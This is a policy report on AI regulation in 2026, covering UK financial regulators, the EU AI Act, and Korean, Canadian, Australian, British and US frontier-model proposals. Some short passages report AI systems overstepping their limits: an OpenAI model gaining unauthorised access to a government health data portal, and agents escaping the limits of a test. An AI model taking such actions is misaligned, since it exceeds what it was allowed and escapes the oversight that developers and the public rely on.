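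Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to make individuals answerable after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold particular bankers responsible for failures. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that staff in jobs that could do serious harm are fit to hold them.

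David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, explained to the Treasury Committee how the two work together. His supervisors ask what the firm designed a product to do, what results customers are getting and what controls lie in between. They also watch complaints, ombudsman cases and sales trends for signs of trouble. They are not coders and would not normally examine an individual model. If customers' results are wrong, the firm has to fix them, and a named person is accountable for the failure. Geale said that "I did not understand it" is no defence. He saw no need for a new senior manager post devoted to AI.

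The FCA took enforcement action against a firm in the high-cost short-term credit market, which includes payday loans, for not adequately understanding what its algorithm was doing. But Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management was unable to handle AI specifically, or of any completed enforcement action over firms' failure to explain decisions to consumers as the Consumer Duty requires. He argued that enforcement is a poor measure, since supervisors had got savings providers to explain their accounts better without it.

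This method finds problems only after they have affected customers. When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the FCA would notice a rogue piece of data in a model, Geale said he did not think it would. The FCA would look for odd results and expect the firm to trace the cause. That may be enough when a chatbot gives wrong answers, because customers complain, but it works less well when someone is never offered a loan because of a model, since that person may not know there is anything to complain about. The FCA can look for such exclusion in the data, and Geale cited its research on insurance, which found no evidence of systemic bias. He promised more work in 2026 on how AI affects insurers' prices.

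Some of the problems also fall outside a financial regulator's job. Bobby Dean, one of the MPs, described a life insurer that raises a customer's premium because their step count has dropped. Geale answered that the insurer must make the terms clear at the start. If better data led insurers to avoid whole communities, he said, that would be a question of social policy, because the FCA cannot force insurers to insure. It can report such gaps to the government, but ministers and Parliament then decide what to do.

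### What the Treasury Committee heard

The committee took 84 written submissions, held four oral sessions and received replies to its letters from six AI and cloud providers. It began in May 2025 with the trade associations for banks, insurers and financial markets (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Hillier later summed up what financial institutions had told the committee as "Nothing to see here", though she said she might be mischaracterising them.

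Three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, with insurers and international banks in the lead, according to the Treasury Committee's report. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the committee that firms rated about 70% of their uses as low-impact, such as identity checks on new customers. In the same survey, which the Bank runs with the FCA, only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and another 46% reported a partial understanding. Later in the session, Mutton instead said that 34% lacked a full understanding, which would be much more reassuring.

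Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, thought partial understanding could be acceptable. A bank needs to know much less about an AI research assistant than about an AI that trades with its money. This is sensible as long as the dangerous uses stay rare. Mutton asked whether firms would move AI into more critical work without a matching increase in understanding, and neither regulator could promise that they wouldn't.

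Firms complained instead that they could not tell how the existing rules applied. The committee agreed, concluding that banks had "little practical clarity", according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. A senior manager, for example, must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but she may not know how much testing is reasonable before she approves a model that even its developers cannot fully explain.

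When the Bank and the FCA consulted in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption but thought live guidance or examples of best practice could help. Sarah Breeden cited that consultation as evidence for the Bank's approach in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The responses support her on the rules, but they also mean that firms had been asking for clearer guidance for more than three years by the time the committee reported.

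The FCA responded at the time by testing products alongside firms. Its Supercharged Sandbox helps firms develop an AI product by giving them artificial datasets, such as ones of typical frauds, and software from the chipmaker Nvidia. AI Live Testing is for firms that have already built one. Rusu told the Treasury Committee about a firm that wanted to replace a typed chatbot with one that could hold a conversation. During testing, the firm would need to add guardrails so that the bot declined to give personal advice. Freshfields' *Navigating the new regulatory momentum* treats live testing as a shift from setting rules to working out solutions with firms.

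The schemes are small. Rusu said 132 firms had applied to the sandbox and around 50 to live testing, and that she accepts about 30% of applicants, whatever the demand. At that rate, about 55 of the roughly 50,000 firms the FCA regulates would get in. She rejected Dean's suggestion that more money would let more firms take part, saying she keeps the groups small to pick the most useful cases. The FCA planned to publish the results so that other firms could learn from them, but a firm outside the scheme would still have to guess whether its own product is similar enough for the results to apply.

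Hillier also asked whether the government's push for growth was making the regulators lenient with AI, and they all denied it. Rusu said consumer protection, market stability and fighting financial crime reinforced one another, and Hall said his mandate had not changed. Their denials were hard to check because none of the witnesses described a case in which growth and safety had conflicted.

### "Wait and see"

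The committee published its report on 20 January 2026. It found that the public and the financial system were "exposed to potential serious harm" because regulators were not doing enough, and it called their approach "wait-and-see", as Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* recounts. In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the MPs made three main recommendations:

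- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed specifically for AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

None of these needs an AI law. The MPs accepted that sector regulators should be in charge but complained that the regulators and the Treasury were not using the powers they had. Their report is therefore a criticism of how Britain has carried out the sector approach, not support for a general AI law.

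### How a stress test for herding would work

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor imagines a severe but plausible shock, such as a deep recession, and each bank calculates whether it would survive. Herding, in which many firms make the same trades at once, is harder to test because it happens between firms. If many trading systems are trained on similar data for similar goals, one piece of bad news can make them all sell at once, and the resulting fall in price can trigger more selling.

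Hall told the Treasury Committee that this could happen in two ways. In the first, an AI trading model is so successful that others copy it or leave the market. A shock then hits when everyone holds the same positions. He compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted. In his view, the fund's bets were far too large, but its model was not wrong. In the second, a widely used model has a flaw that nobody notices until market conditions change.

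When trading agents behave similarly, their combined order can be much larger. Suppose 100 agents each place orders of about the same size. If they decide independently, most of the buying and selling cancels out, and their combined order is typically about 10 times as large as one agent's. With a correlation of just 0.1 between each pair, it is about 33 times as large, and if they all act alike, it is 100 times as large.

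The correlation can also jump in a crisis. Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited mortgage-based securities in New York in 2007, told the regulators that he had had no idea what was in the models and now felt slight déjà vu. Hall replied that those models assumed American mortgages would mostly fail independently, but then homeowners across the country got into trouble at the same time. An AI test based on agents' behaviour in calm markets could underestimate the correlation in the same way.

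The Bank has already run one system-wide exercise, though not on AI. Banks, insurers and funds reported what they would buy or sell after a shock, and the Bank worked out how those trades would affect prices and other firms. An AI version might start with a sudden fall in the price of British government bonds. Each firm would report which decisions its AI makes and how the AI would react. The Bank would add up the trades, estimate the new price, and repeat the process until the market settled or crashed. Running the exercise again with more varied AI agents would show how much of the fall came from the original agents' similarity.

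But a firm may not know what its AI would do in a market unlike any in its training data. One way to find out is to put AI agents into an artificial market and watch them trade. Breeden told the committee that the Bank is working on such simulations with foreign counterparts. The simulations could also test remedies, such as giving agents objectives that take account of public policy goals as well as profit. The results will depend heavily on how closely the simulated agents resemble those used by trading firms, which have good commercial reasons to keep theirs secret.

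Hall also suggested that testers use AI to search for the conditions that make a trading model fail. This could be especially useful for finding flaws like those that surprised banks in 2008, because humans tend to design scenarios around dangers that people already worry about.

### The regulators reply

In responses the committee published on 16 April, the government and both regulators rejected the "wait-and-see" label, as Wiles reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. It was gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

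The Bank gave the fullest defence. Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, listed principles issued in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, a forum with industry on AI, a fourth edition of the survey, and two cyberattack scenarios for firms to test themselves against. The Bank planned to build on the principles in 2026, and it helps to chair the industry group that produced the scenarios. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The evidence so far suggested that firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but she warned that the risks could grow quickly.

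The label was unfair as a description of effort, because the Bank had plainly been busy. But much of the work on Breeden's list is monitoring and discussion, and by January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and the regulators had not run an AI stress test. In October, Hall had called the risks "hypothetical future worlds" and said the job for now was to monitor them and then respond. That is fairly close to waiting and seeing, though it is quite a reasonable policy when most uses of AI are minor.

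The FCA told the committee that it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI required a different approach. It nonetheless agreed to share examples of best practice, Computer Weekly reported.

The timing helped the MPs because, days earlier, Anthropic had launched Mythos, a model whose coding skill could help people find and exploit security flaws. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Insurance Journal (2026) also reported that Hillier was pleased with the Bank's reply but "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". Hillier belongs to the governing Labour Party, so ministers could not dismiss her criticism as an opposition attack.

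### Where the recommendations stand

The FCA met the deadline for guidance, at least formally. In July it published a review of how AI will change retail finance, which it had launched in the month of the MPs' report (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). On 19 October it published examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing schemes, which it updated on 1 December. They include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, 2026). The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

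On 24 November the FCA added its expectations for AI agents, addressing them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms (summary of *Our approach to Agentic AI*, 2026). Financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Firms must also communicate transparently with customers (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026).

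This is a considerable change for a regulator that had said in April it was steering away from guidance, but it is doubtful that it amounts to the "comprehensive" guidance the MPs wanted. Examples help a firm whose product resembles one of them, but a firm with a new kind of product still has to reason by analogy. Telling a senior manager that she is responsible if the firm's AI agent makes a harmful payment also does not explain which precautions would have been enough.

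In April the Bank committed to scenario analysis, simulations and AI scenarios within existing stress tests, but it does not appear to have published results from an AI-specific test by early December. The committee also pressed the Bank on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Hillier wrote to the governor about them on 25 June, and he replied two weeks later (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

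The clearest change concerned critical third parties, suppliers that regulators may oversee directly because so many financial firms depend on them. Such oversight addresses the risk that firms, each choosing the biggest supplier for good reasons, together leave the financial system too dependent on it. Hall told the Treasury Committee that the three largest suppliers in each category provided almost 75% of the cloud services that financial firms reported using for AI, about 45% of the models and about 30% of the data. The share for models had almost doubled in two years.

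The regulators had rules for such suppliers from 1 January 2025, but the rules applied to a company only once the Treasury had designated it (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026)). On 10 July 2026 the minister, Rachel Blake, told the committee that the Treasury had chosen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)). Oversight began three days later. The companies must now test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. By then the EU had designated 19 technology firms under its own regime for finance (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

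Five more suppliers followed on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. That brought the total to nine, and the Treasury expects it to stay small, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). BlackRock is on the list because it sells investment management technology to other financial institutions.

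Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but the Treasury designated only their businesses that sell cloud services in Europe, and the regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on. Some AI may be supervised as part of those services. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that a model is hard to separate from the cloud it runs on, because firms tend to buy the two together. Still, the MPs asked the Treasury to designate the major "AI and cloud providers", and so far it has designated the cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

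Oversight could go further without new legislation. Breeden confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its service would threaten financial stability. The case for designation may not have been strong in 2026, when most uses were still minor, but it will strengthen as banks hand more important work to a few models.

Even then, designation would deal with only part of the problem. The regime aims to prevent failures and disruptions of service, but a model could lead a hundred trading desks to sell at the same moment while working without interruption. Designation would also cover only what the developer supplies to finance. A hospital that relied on the same model would need its own regulator to act, and neither regulator would be responsible for what the developer does before it sells the model.

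## The case for a general AI law graded by risk

If a British bank's AI turns down a loan, the applicant can complain about a firm that the FCA supervises, but hiring has no equivalent regulator for applicants rejected by an employer's software. Equality and data protection law still apply, but they help only applicants who suspect that something went wrong. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that young people were missing out on shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them. He later asked the minister what happens in a field with no competent regulator (Hansard, 2026).

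Supporters of a general AI law point to gaps between the rules for different sectors. Under a single statute, a person treated unfairly by an AI system would have the same basic rights whether the system belonged to a bank, an employer or a welfare office.

Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria who has studied privacy policy for more than 40 years, made this case to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in the Canadian study. He said that the many laws, guidelines and codes that already apply to AI are complicated and incomplete, and that he could hardly imagine Canada managing without an overarching AI statute. He wanted it to ban the most manipulative systems, require risk assessments for high-risk ones, especially those that profile people, and give people a way to challenge automated decisions made without effective human oversight. He thought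 the EU's AI Act had got its categories about right, despite flaws in implementation, and warned members that they would hear a lot of criticism of it as too prescriptive.

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, described the gaps in more detail to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Canada has a good deal of AI regulation, including privacy law, guidance from human rights commissions and a directive on automated decisions that has applied to the federal public service since 2019, but a KPMG survey found that 92% of Canadians believed it had none. Many of the measures are voluntary, with little oversight, and people who don't follow the subject closely have trouble finding them. Scassa asked for a national body to coordinate these measures and hear people's concerns about public and private AI systems.

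Scassa's proposal is more modest than Bennett's. A coordinator could tell a rejected applicant where to complain, but it could not by itself turn voluntary guidance into binding duties. She accepted that some duties might have to become compulsory and that existing regulators might need new powers and more money.

Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. At least 13 regulators have AI responsibilities, but none is dedicated to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Holmes (2026) argued in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that these bodies lack the capacity and expertise to regulate AI meaningfully. A new statute would provide these only if the government also paid for staff.

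Supporters also think companies would benefit. Bennett said regulatory certainty can lower legal and reputational risks for companies that build at scale. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told the Lords that AI in legal services raises the same questions about confidentiality, bias and transparency as AI elsewhere. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary. With shared principles, a company that sells the same document-reading software to law firms, banks and hospitals would not have to work out three different meanings of "transparent".

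Supporters want the law's duties graded by risk because most AI needs no special law. Julien Billot runs Scale AI, a Montreal organisation that helps fund AI projects in Canadian companies. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that about 90% of its 200 projects used older techniques such as machine learning and operations research. One reduces the fluid needed to de-ice aircraft, and another helps cities plan pothole repairs. Billot had signed a petition for AI regulation, but he said projects like these raised few of the issues that worry the public. Requiring the same paperwork for planning pothole repairs as for deciding on loans would add work and do little else.

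### A loan application under the EU's AI Act

The EU's act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Suppose a software company sells a European bank a system that scores applicants for personal loans. The company first has to check the act's list of banned uses. These include AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, AI that infers employees' emotions at work, and "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context. A score based on income and repayment history doesn't fall into any of these categories.

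The company then checks the list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not lending to companies or detecting financial fraud. Some systems on the list can be exempt from the stricter duties if they do only a narrow task, such as sorting documents. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, so the loan scorer is high-risk.

Before selling the model, the company must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, such as the model giving low scores to people returning from parental leave. It must also check its training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The act lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions, because a company that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can't easily tell whether its model disadvantages one group.

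A company that makes an AI system for scoring loan applicants assesses the system itself, signs a declaration that it complies with the act, and registers it in an EU database. No outside body has to approve it. This process is much lighter than the approval process for a medicine, although critics of the act often treat the two as similar.

The bank has duties too. It must follow the company's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Before first using the system, it must also assess how the scores could affect people's fundamental rights. A loan officer must be able to overrule a score, but if she handles a hundred applications a day and has to justify each score she overrules, she will probably accept most of them. This tendency is called automation bias, and the act's main remedy is to make sure that overseers are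 aware of it, which seems unlikely to change much.

The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Rejected applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and can complain to the authorities. If the bank or the software company neglects its duties, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7%.

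In banking, the national financial supervisor normally enforces these requirements. The act also lets banks meet some of their duties through governance rules they already follow. A general law therefore doesn't have to add a new AI regulator, which weakens one of the main arguments for leaving AI regulation to each sector. A supervisor that already knows banking can enforce the same duties that its counterparts enforce in other industries.

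The act does less for redress than supporters of general laws tend to promise, because it gives the applicant no right to compensation. She has to sue for that under discrimination, data protection or consumer law, and may struggle to show what went wrong inside a model she has never seen. The European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, an academic submission in Britain, recommended a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination, which would require a lender to show that its system had not discriminated.

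### Two laws on the books, with the penalties still to come

The EU and South Korea have passed general AI laws. Lawmakers in Canada, Australia and the UK have considered one but not passed it.

| Jurisdiction | Proposal or law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force, but the duties on high-risk uses have not started |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
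| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Died in January 2025, with no successor announced |
| Australia | Senate committee's call for a general law | Not adopted; the government plans a law for frontier developers |
| United Kingdom | Lord Holmes's private member's bill | Stalled after its first reading; the government prefers regulation by sector |

The EU's bans have applied since February 2025. The duties on loan scoring and similar uses were due on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they moved the date to August 2028. The technical standards defining adequate testing were not ready, and several member states had been slow to appoint authorities. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk.

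The sixteen-month delay for loan scoring will have effects after it ends, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before they started, unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a loan scorer in the autumn of 2027 could use it for years without meeting those duties. The delay also weakens the argument that a general law gives companies certainty, since companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than those that waited.

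South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act in December 2024. The act sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in loan screening, hiring, energy, drinking water and health care. A company that offers a loan-scoring system must tell users in advance that the system relies on AI, manage the risks, arrange human oversight and explain results as far as is technically possible. Unlike the EU's act, the Korean act has no list of banned uses.

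Korea's penalties are much smaller than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The government can fine a company that fails to notify users, a foreign company that fails to appoint a required local representative, or a company that disobeys an order to correct a violation. A lender with a poor risk plan would therefore be fined only if it also ignored an order to improve the plan. For a bank with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties would be €300 million, while Korea's maximum would be less than €20,000.

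The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the first are not expected before 2027. Fines of this size won't change a large company's plans. Like Japan's law, Korea's therefore depends on government orders and companies' concern for their reputations, but it gives companies specific duties that an official or a journalist can check.

### Why Canada's bill died

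Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part 3 of a larger bill, C-27, which would also have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law. The government introduced the bill in June 2022. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session as he prepared to resign. Parliament had already had two and a half years to pass it, so the end of the session only partly explains why it failed.

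Scassa told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the bill surprised industry, academics and civil society because the government had held no public consultation on it. An official document explaining the approach came out nine months later. By then, in her view, misconceptions about the bill had formed that made it very difficult to move forward. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the bill was introduced, and the text was not ready for generative AI.

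The bill was also narrower than its name suggested. It imposed duties only for "high-impact" systems, which it initially did not define. The minister later proposed categories that mostly concerned decisions about people, such as employment and the use of biometric data. According to Scassa, this left out industrial and manufacturing systems, which can also carry serious risks. The bill would not have applied to the federal public service, the defence department, the security agencies or companies supplying them with AI. It would therefore not have covered much of what the committee is now studying under the heading of strategic industries.

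Michael Geist considered the bill a rushed copy of the European approach and did not want it revived. Bennett told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a new statute could keep the old name or take another, as long as it was more comprehensive, had credible oversight and followed wide consultation. Both men agree that the process failed. Bennett suggested citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue in depth and make recommendations, because he thought AI would affect people too broadly for the usual consultation with interest groups to be enough.

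On 15 June 2026, Gabriel Ste-Marie told the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the new national strategy was interesting on promoting AI but contained nothing on oversight. He asked whether another bill like part 3 of C-27 would accompany it. Solomon said he wanted to make sure he was answering the right question, then went through the strategy's targets. When Ste-Marie pressed him on protection for artists, Solomon cited the strategy's programme for creators and the new social media and privacy bills, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

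Later in the hearing, Ste-Marie asked why the strategy covered markets and suppliers in Europe but not harmonised regulation. In reply, Solomon mentioned a technology alliance with Germany, the merger of Cohere with the German company Aleph Alpha, and Canada's voluntary code. He did not rule out a general AI law, but if he had been preparing one, he would have had good reason to say so. In March, Scassa had told members that the signals against reviving the old bill seemed clear.

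The privacy bill may instead do some of what a general law would do for Canadians. It would require openness about automated decisions, which would help people find out that an algorithm had assessed them. Openness is a much smaller duty than testing the algorithm for bias before using it on anyone.

### Australia and Britain choose narrower rules

The Australian Senate set up a committee on AI adoption in March 2024, with a senator from the governing Labor Party as chair and a Green as deputy. That November, its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses across the whole economy. The law would define high risk by principles and add a list of examples that lawmakers could extend, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The list would make it clear to a lender that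 loan scoring is covered, while the principles would leave room for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Members of the conservative Coalition, then in opposition, disagreed. McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges but did not want a framework that got in the way of AI's opportunities. The Labor government had been consulting on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including the option of a general law. It then changed course, and its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025 according to the employment department, DEWR, relied mainly on existing law.

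Ministers did not table their formal response to the committee (Australian Government, 2026) until 1 April 2026, although the Senate expects a response within three months. In July they set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy and announced mandatory power and water rules for large data centres, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

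An incident then pushed the government towards legislation, but narrower than a general AI law. In September OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal in June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that a new regulator would enforce safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The planned standards cover companies that develop the most advanced models, so an Australian refused a loan by a biased algorithm will still depend on existing law.

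In June 2026, the House of Lords debated whether Britain needs a cross-sector AI law, but peers had no bill to vote on. Holmes had introduced a private member's bill for one on 4 March 2025, but it got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill 2024-26* rates such bills' chances of becoming law as extremely low. A new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, which normally ends any private member's bill that has not passed.

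An earlier version of the text, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, shows what Holmes has in mind. It would create an AI Authority, put regulatory principles into statute, and provide for sandboxes and AI officers in businesses. It has no European-style list of high-risk uses. In practice it is closer to Scassa's coordinating body than to Bennett's statute, with the advantage that regulators could not ignore the principles.

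Several peers wanted something in between. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short act that would require existing regulators to adopt common principles. Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives, thought no single regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued that defence needs its own approach. She said an American targeting system was making 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check that each target was legitimate, when US weapons hit a primary school in Iran. The EU's act, the broadest general AI law so far, also excludes military AI, which leaves a gap in one of the most dangerous sectors.

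The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said the government believed in regulating most AI at the point of use. In January it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation. Harper asked why ministers had dropped their commitment to cross-sector legislation, and she answered that regulators understand the risks and the competition in their own sectors. His question confused a cross-sector law with the one the government had promised in 2024. As the Labour peer Lord Watson pointed out in the same debate, that promise was to bind the developers of the most powerful models, which would not have helped with hiring or loans.

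Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. On 16 July, six weeks after Holmes described a gap in the law, the government again defended "context-specific regulation" in the Lords and said it would act if it found gaps, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

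### Cost, vagueness and ageing rules

Opponents expect a general law to hurt small companies most. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, told the Lords that more red tape would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". Scassa's evidence partly counters this argument, because she found that the current scattered rules are also particularly burdensome for small and medium-sized firms, which have to find the rules before they can follow them. Grading by risk would also help, since it would impose no duties on Billot's pothole software. But a start-up whose only product screens job applicants would face most of the duties at once. The EU's act reduces the burden on such firms through simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but does not remove it.

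Yoshua Bengio told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that regulation causing Europe to fall behind in AI was a myth. He blamed a lack of confidence and cautious investors, in both Europe and Canada. He may be right about the past, but he can't yet show that the act's high-risk duties are affordable, because companies have not had to meet them.

A general law also has to describe high-risk uses in words that fit every industry. Canada's bill left the definition until later, so businesses could not tell whether it would apply to them. The EU wrote a list, which is clearer but can leave out important uses. The Commission can add to the list within certain limits. The Australian committee's mix of principles and examples might have been more flexible still, but it might also have led to more court disputes over what the principles mean.

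Technology can also outpace a law's text, as ChatGPT did with the Canadian bill. ChatGPT forced EU lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating their act. Scassa expected AI agents to be the next challenge. Bengio proposed regulating harm without prescribing a method, as governments do with bridges and planes. Companies would have to demonstrate that their products were safe but could choose how. Such a rule would stay relevant as technology changes, but a small lender would learn very little from it about how much testing is enough.

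Bennett's solution was co-regulation, in which companies or industry associations write detailed codes and the state punishes those that don't comply. The EU similarly left the details of its law to technical standards. Specialists can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, but they were late with the first version of the EU standards, which delayed the law.

Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, thought most approaches put too much weight on checks before release. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI systems now change after release, so companies need to monitor them continuously and step in when they fail. The EU's act does require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. The value of that requirement depends heavily on how much monitoring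 regulators demand, since few people would accept an annual review of a system that approves loans every minute.

General-purpose models cause more trouble for a law that grades AI by its use, because they have no fixed use. Suppose a small lender asks a general AI assistant to rank its loan applicants instead of buying a loan scorer. Under the EU's act, the lender has turned the assistant into a high-risk system and takes on the duties of the company that built it, including documenting training data the lender has never seen. The assistant's developer can avoid having to help the lender by stating clearly that customers must not use the assistant for high-risk purposes.

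## The case for binding limits on the most capable AI models

*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from MPs on the House of Commons science committee to Britain's AI minister, notes that several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. The danger arose during testing, before any bank, hospital or employer was involved, so no sector regulator was responsible for it. A law that grades AI by its use would not have covered it either, because the agents were not yet in use.

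The basic argument for regulating frontier models directly is that their risks begin before release. A developer trains a model on vast amounts of data and may find out only later what it can do. The developer then tests the model, and often uses it inside the company, before selling it to anyone. During that time a thief could steal the model, or the model could break into other systems. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. Supporters therefore want developers to have legal duties that begin well before release.

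Supporters of binding limits disagree about how far the limits should go. Moderate supporters would require developers to test their models, publish the results, report accidents and obey an official who can block a release. Others want governments to halt or ban the most dangerous systems.

Both groups doubt that voluntary promises will hold. David Duvenaud, who worked on Anthropic's safety policy, gave the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology an example. He said Anthropic had intended never to release a model it couldn't prove was safe, but then found it couldn't prove its models were either safe or dangerous. Stopping alone would have destroyed the company "to no one's benefit", he said, so it dropped the provision about two weeks before he testified in March. If a law bound every developer, a company could keep such a promise without losing its business to rivals that hadn't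 made one.

### What Bengio asked for

Yoshua Bengio told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that companies should be open about how they manage risks while building and deploying AI. He said they should also have to demonstrate that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate. He described this as the template for recent laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, and said China had similar laws.

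He also played down the burden. He said Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models commits companies to what they were already doing, but makes the public reports compulsory and lets the regulator stop "certain things" if something goes wrong. All but one of the American companies had accepted it.

The demonstration seems unlikely to be both that easy and that protective. Bengio said that companies cannot mathematically guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and Anthropic's experience suggests that no developer could pass a strict version of his test, which would then amount to a moratorium. A loose version would mostly turn existing company practice into law. That would still help, because a company under commercial pressure could no longer quietly abandon the practice. Lawmakers who like Bengio's proposal have to decide how much risk to allow.

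### The Great American AI Act, provision by provision

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would override some state laws, but its first title also contains a detailed scheme for regulating frontier developers.

The scheme covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about a month. A company counts as a "frontier developer" if it has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

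The draft covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

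| Section | Main provisions | Enforcement or limits |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Writes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, into law, with $100 million a year for three years | Governments may not use what companies share with it under this section to regulate them |
| 111 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; every frontier developer publishes a risk report with each new model and reports serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
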